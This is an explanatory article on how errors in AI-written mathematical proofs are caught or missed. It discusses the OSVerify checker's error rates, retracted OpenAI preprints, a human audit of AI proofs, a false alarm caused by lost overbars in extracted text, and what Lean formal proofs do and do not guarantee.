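OSVerify also misses errors. The researchers tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them flawed, deliberately using weak models. They set its threshold so that it rejected no more than 5% of the sound solutions, which here means at most one of 35. With the model gpt-oss-120b, it then missed 42% of the flawed solutions and rejected 58%, compared with 36% when the same model judged each solution 16 times and the researchers counted its votes. These rates do not carry over to the eleven preprints, for which OSVerify ran on the much stronger GPT-6 Astra.

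The researchers also give a formula for how much reading such a program leaves to experts. If a share p of proofs are sound, and the program rejects a share T of flawed proofs and F of sound ones, then

proofs to read per sound proof found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F)).

If one proof in ten is sound, an expert without a program reads ten proofs for each sound one. Given the test results above and F at 5%, voting reduces that number to about seven and OSVerify to about five. Four of those five are still flawed, and their errors may be harder to spot than most because OSVerify has already missed them.

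### Drafts that passed repeated AI checks

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes two more cases in which AI checks passed a flawed draft. In one, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture by Kamnitzer, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof again.

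The other case was an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex found no error. OSVerify found an error that affected three places in the draft, and suggested fixes. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra that Codex had used, so its search method probably mattered more than the model's strength.

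Twelve clean reports are much weaker evidence that a proof is correct if the checkers tend to miss the same errors, as two human graders can. If each check had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, at least one of the twelve would have found it 93% of the time. Either each check had a very small chance of finding it, or the checks tended to fail for the same reason.

Both cases come from someone with a stake in the program, and Liu is also an author of the Manin constant proof. An account written to show what OSVerify can do is unlikely to include drafts where OSVerify missed an error that another check found.

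### One sign error in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, that reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. Someone reading either of those two could have checked all of its new reasoning without seeing the error.

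OpenAI announced the error itself, but that does not establish who noticed it first, or whether it was a person or a program.

The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs and corrected statements to a fix to one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see one error spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more.

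The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This counts only manuscripts in which someone found something to change within two days, so the true share with errors is probably much higher. All eleven preprints that OSVerify examined contained a mistake, and they apparently belong to the same collection, since Liu's notes cite the same OpenAI release for both. If the eleven were a random sample, that result would imply that at least three quarters of the collection contained mistakes. But all eleven were about central problems, so their proofs may have been longer and harder than most.

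### A human audit of ten results

Reviewers found much less wrong with an earlier release. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results by an internal model, including the existence of a non-sofic group, an open question in algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) organised a human audit, described in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*. By 27 August they had collected 18 assessments, which together covered all ten chapters. Further checking confirmed no substantive error in a principal result.

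The reviewers reported no serious errors, which is good news about the ten results but weak evidence that human reviewers catch errors. OpenAI had released each result with a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so the main theorems were very unlikely to be wrong. Careful and careless reviewers alike would have reported no serious errors.

The audit was also less independent than the number of assessments suggests. The Sienickis warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers, and that some reviewers checked far more than others. The Sienickis also contributed to the assessments and used AI to help with checking and writing. They say that parts of Chapter 8 still need closer study.

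Other researchers have since built on several of the results. Some reused the mechanism behind Chapter 3, and one proved a stronger version of the theorem in Chapter 7. Mathematicians who reuse an argument in a new setting have a practical reason to notice if it fails, although some of these follow-ups also had help from AI.

### A false alarm caused by a missing overbar

In their own report on Chapter 6, the Sienickis at first claimed to have found an error. The chapter is about two cooperating players who play n copies of a game at once. One step needs a set D of copies such that, if the players win every copy in D, their average chance of winning one of the others is at least 1 − δ, for a small number δ.

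The proof builds D one copy at a time:

1. Start with D empty.
2. Work out the average chance of losing a copy outside D, given that the players win all those in D.
3. If this average is above δ, at least one copy must have a chance of losing above δ. Add that copy to D and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

Each addition multiplies the chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. That chance cannot fall below ϑ, the chance of winning all n copies, so the process stops after at most log(1/ϑ)/δ additions.

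In the typeset proof, W means winning a copy and W with a bar over it means losing it. The Sienickis had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software that dropped the bar, so in their version the process continued whenever the average chance of winning, rather than losing, was above δ.

They constructed a counterexample to this rule with two copies and δ = 0.1. The players win both copies with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both.

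| Version | Continue if | Value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typeset proof | Average chance of losing is above 0.1 | 0.05 | The process stops at once, correctly, because 0.95 is at least 0.9 |
| Extracted text | Average chance of winning is above 0.1 | 0.95 | The process continues, but neither copy has a chance of losing above 0.1 |

The counterexample is valid, but it refutes a formula that is not in OpenAI's proof. The Sienickis withdrew their objection in a revised version on 25 August, after going back to the typeset page.

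The Sienickis' objection named a specific step, explained what was wrong and supported this with numbers. A second reviewer who checked only the counterexample would have agreed with them. They now recommend looking at the typeset page whenever an objection depends on a mark that text extraction can lose, such as a bar, a subscript or a minus sign. The same advice applies to AI reviewers that read extracted text.

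### What a Lean proof leaves for the reader

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the ones before. A wrong sign or a false lemma would make the check fail, so the reader does not have to verify the steps. The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended.

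Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about a certain kind of prime number, but a mistake in the definition restricts the theorem to even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so any claim about all of them is true, and the proof checker Lean will accept a proof. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the fact the author wanted to prove.

Sienicki and Sienicki made this comparison for Chapter 6. The formal theorem allows any finite set of questions and answers and any probabilities for the questions, and they found no obvious way it was weaker than the written one. They also noted that, according to its documentation, the project doesn't use "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof, and relies only on the standard axioms.

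Experts can disagree about whether a formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. In September 2026, OpenAI released about 230,000 lines of Lean code proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions such a dispute about this result. Lean cannot settle the dispute because the informal statement is not written in Lean.

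Writing a proof in Lean can save readers a great deal of time. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Reading it all at one line per second would take 197 days without a break, but a person who wants to know what it proves needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

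The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Boldt reports that language models have found flaws in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that let defective proofs pass. He still considers a formal proof much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal one, and argues that anyone who publishes an AI-written result should provide a formal proof.

An article can contain a wrong step even when Lean has verified its theorem, because the Lean proof is a separate document and does not check the written one. Someone who learns the argument from the article could learn the mistake too. Many AI-written results have no formal proof at all. About half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October were unverified at the time, so readers had to check every step themselves.
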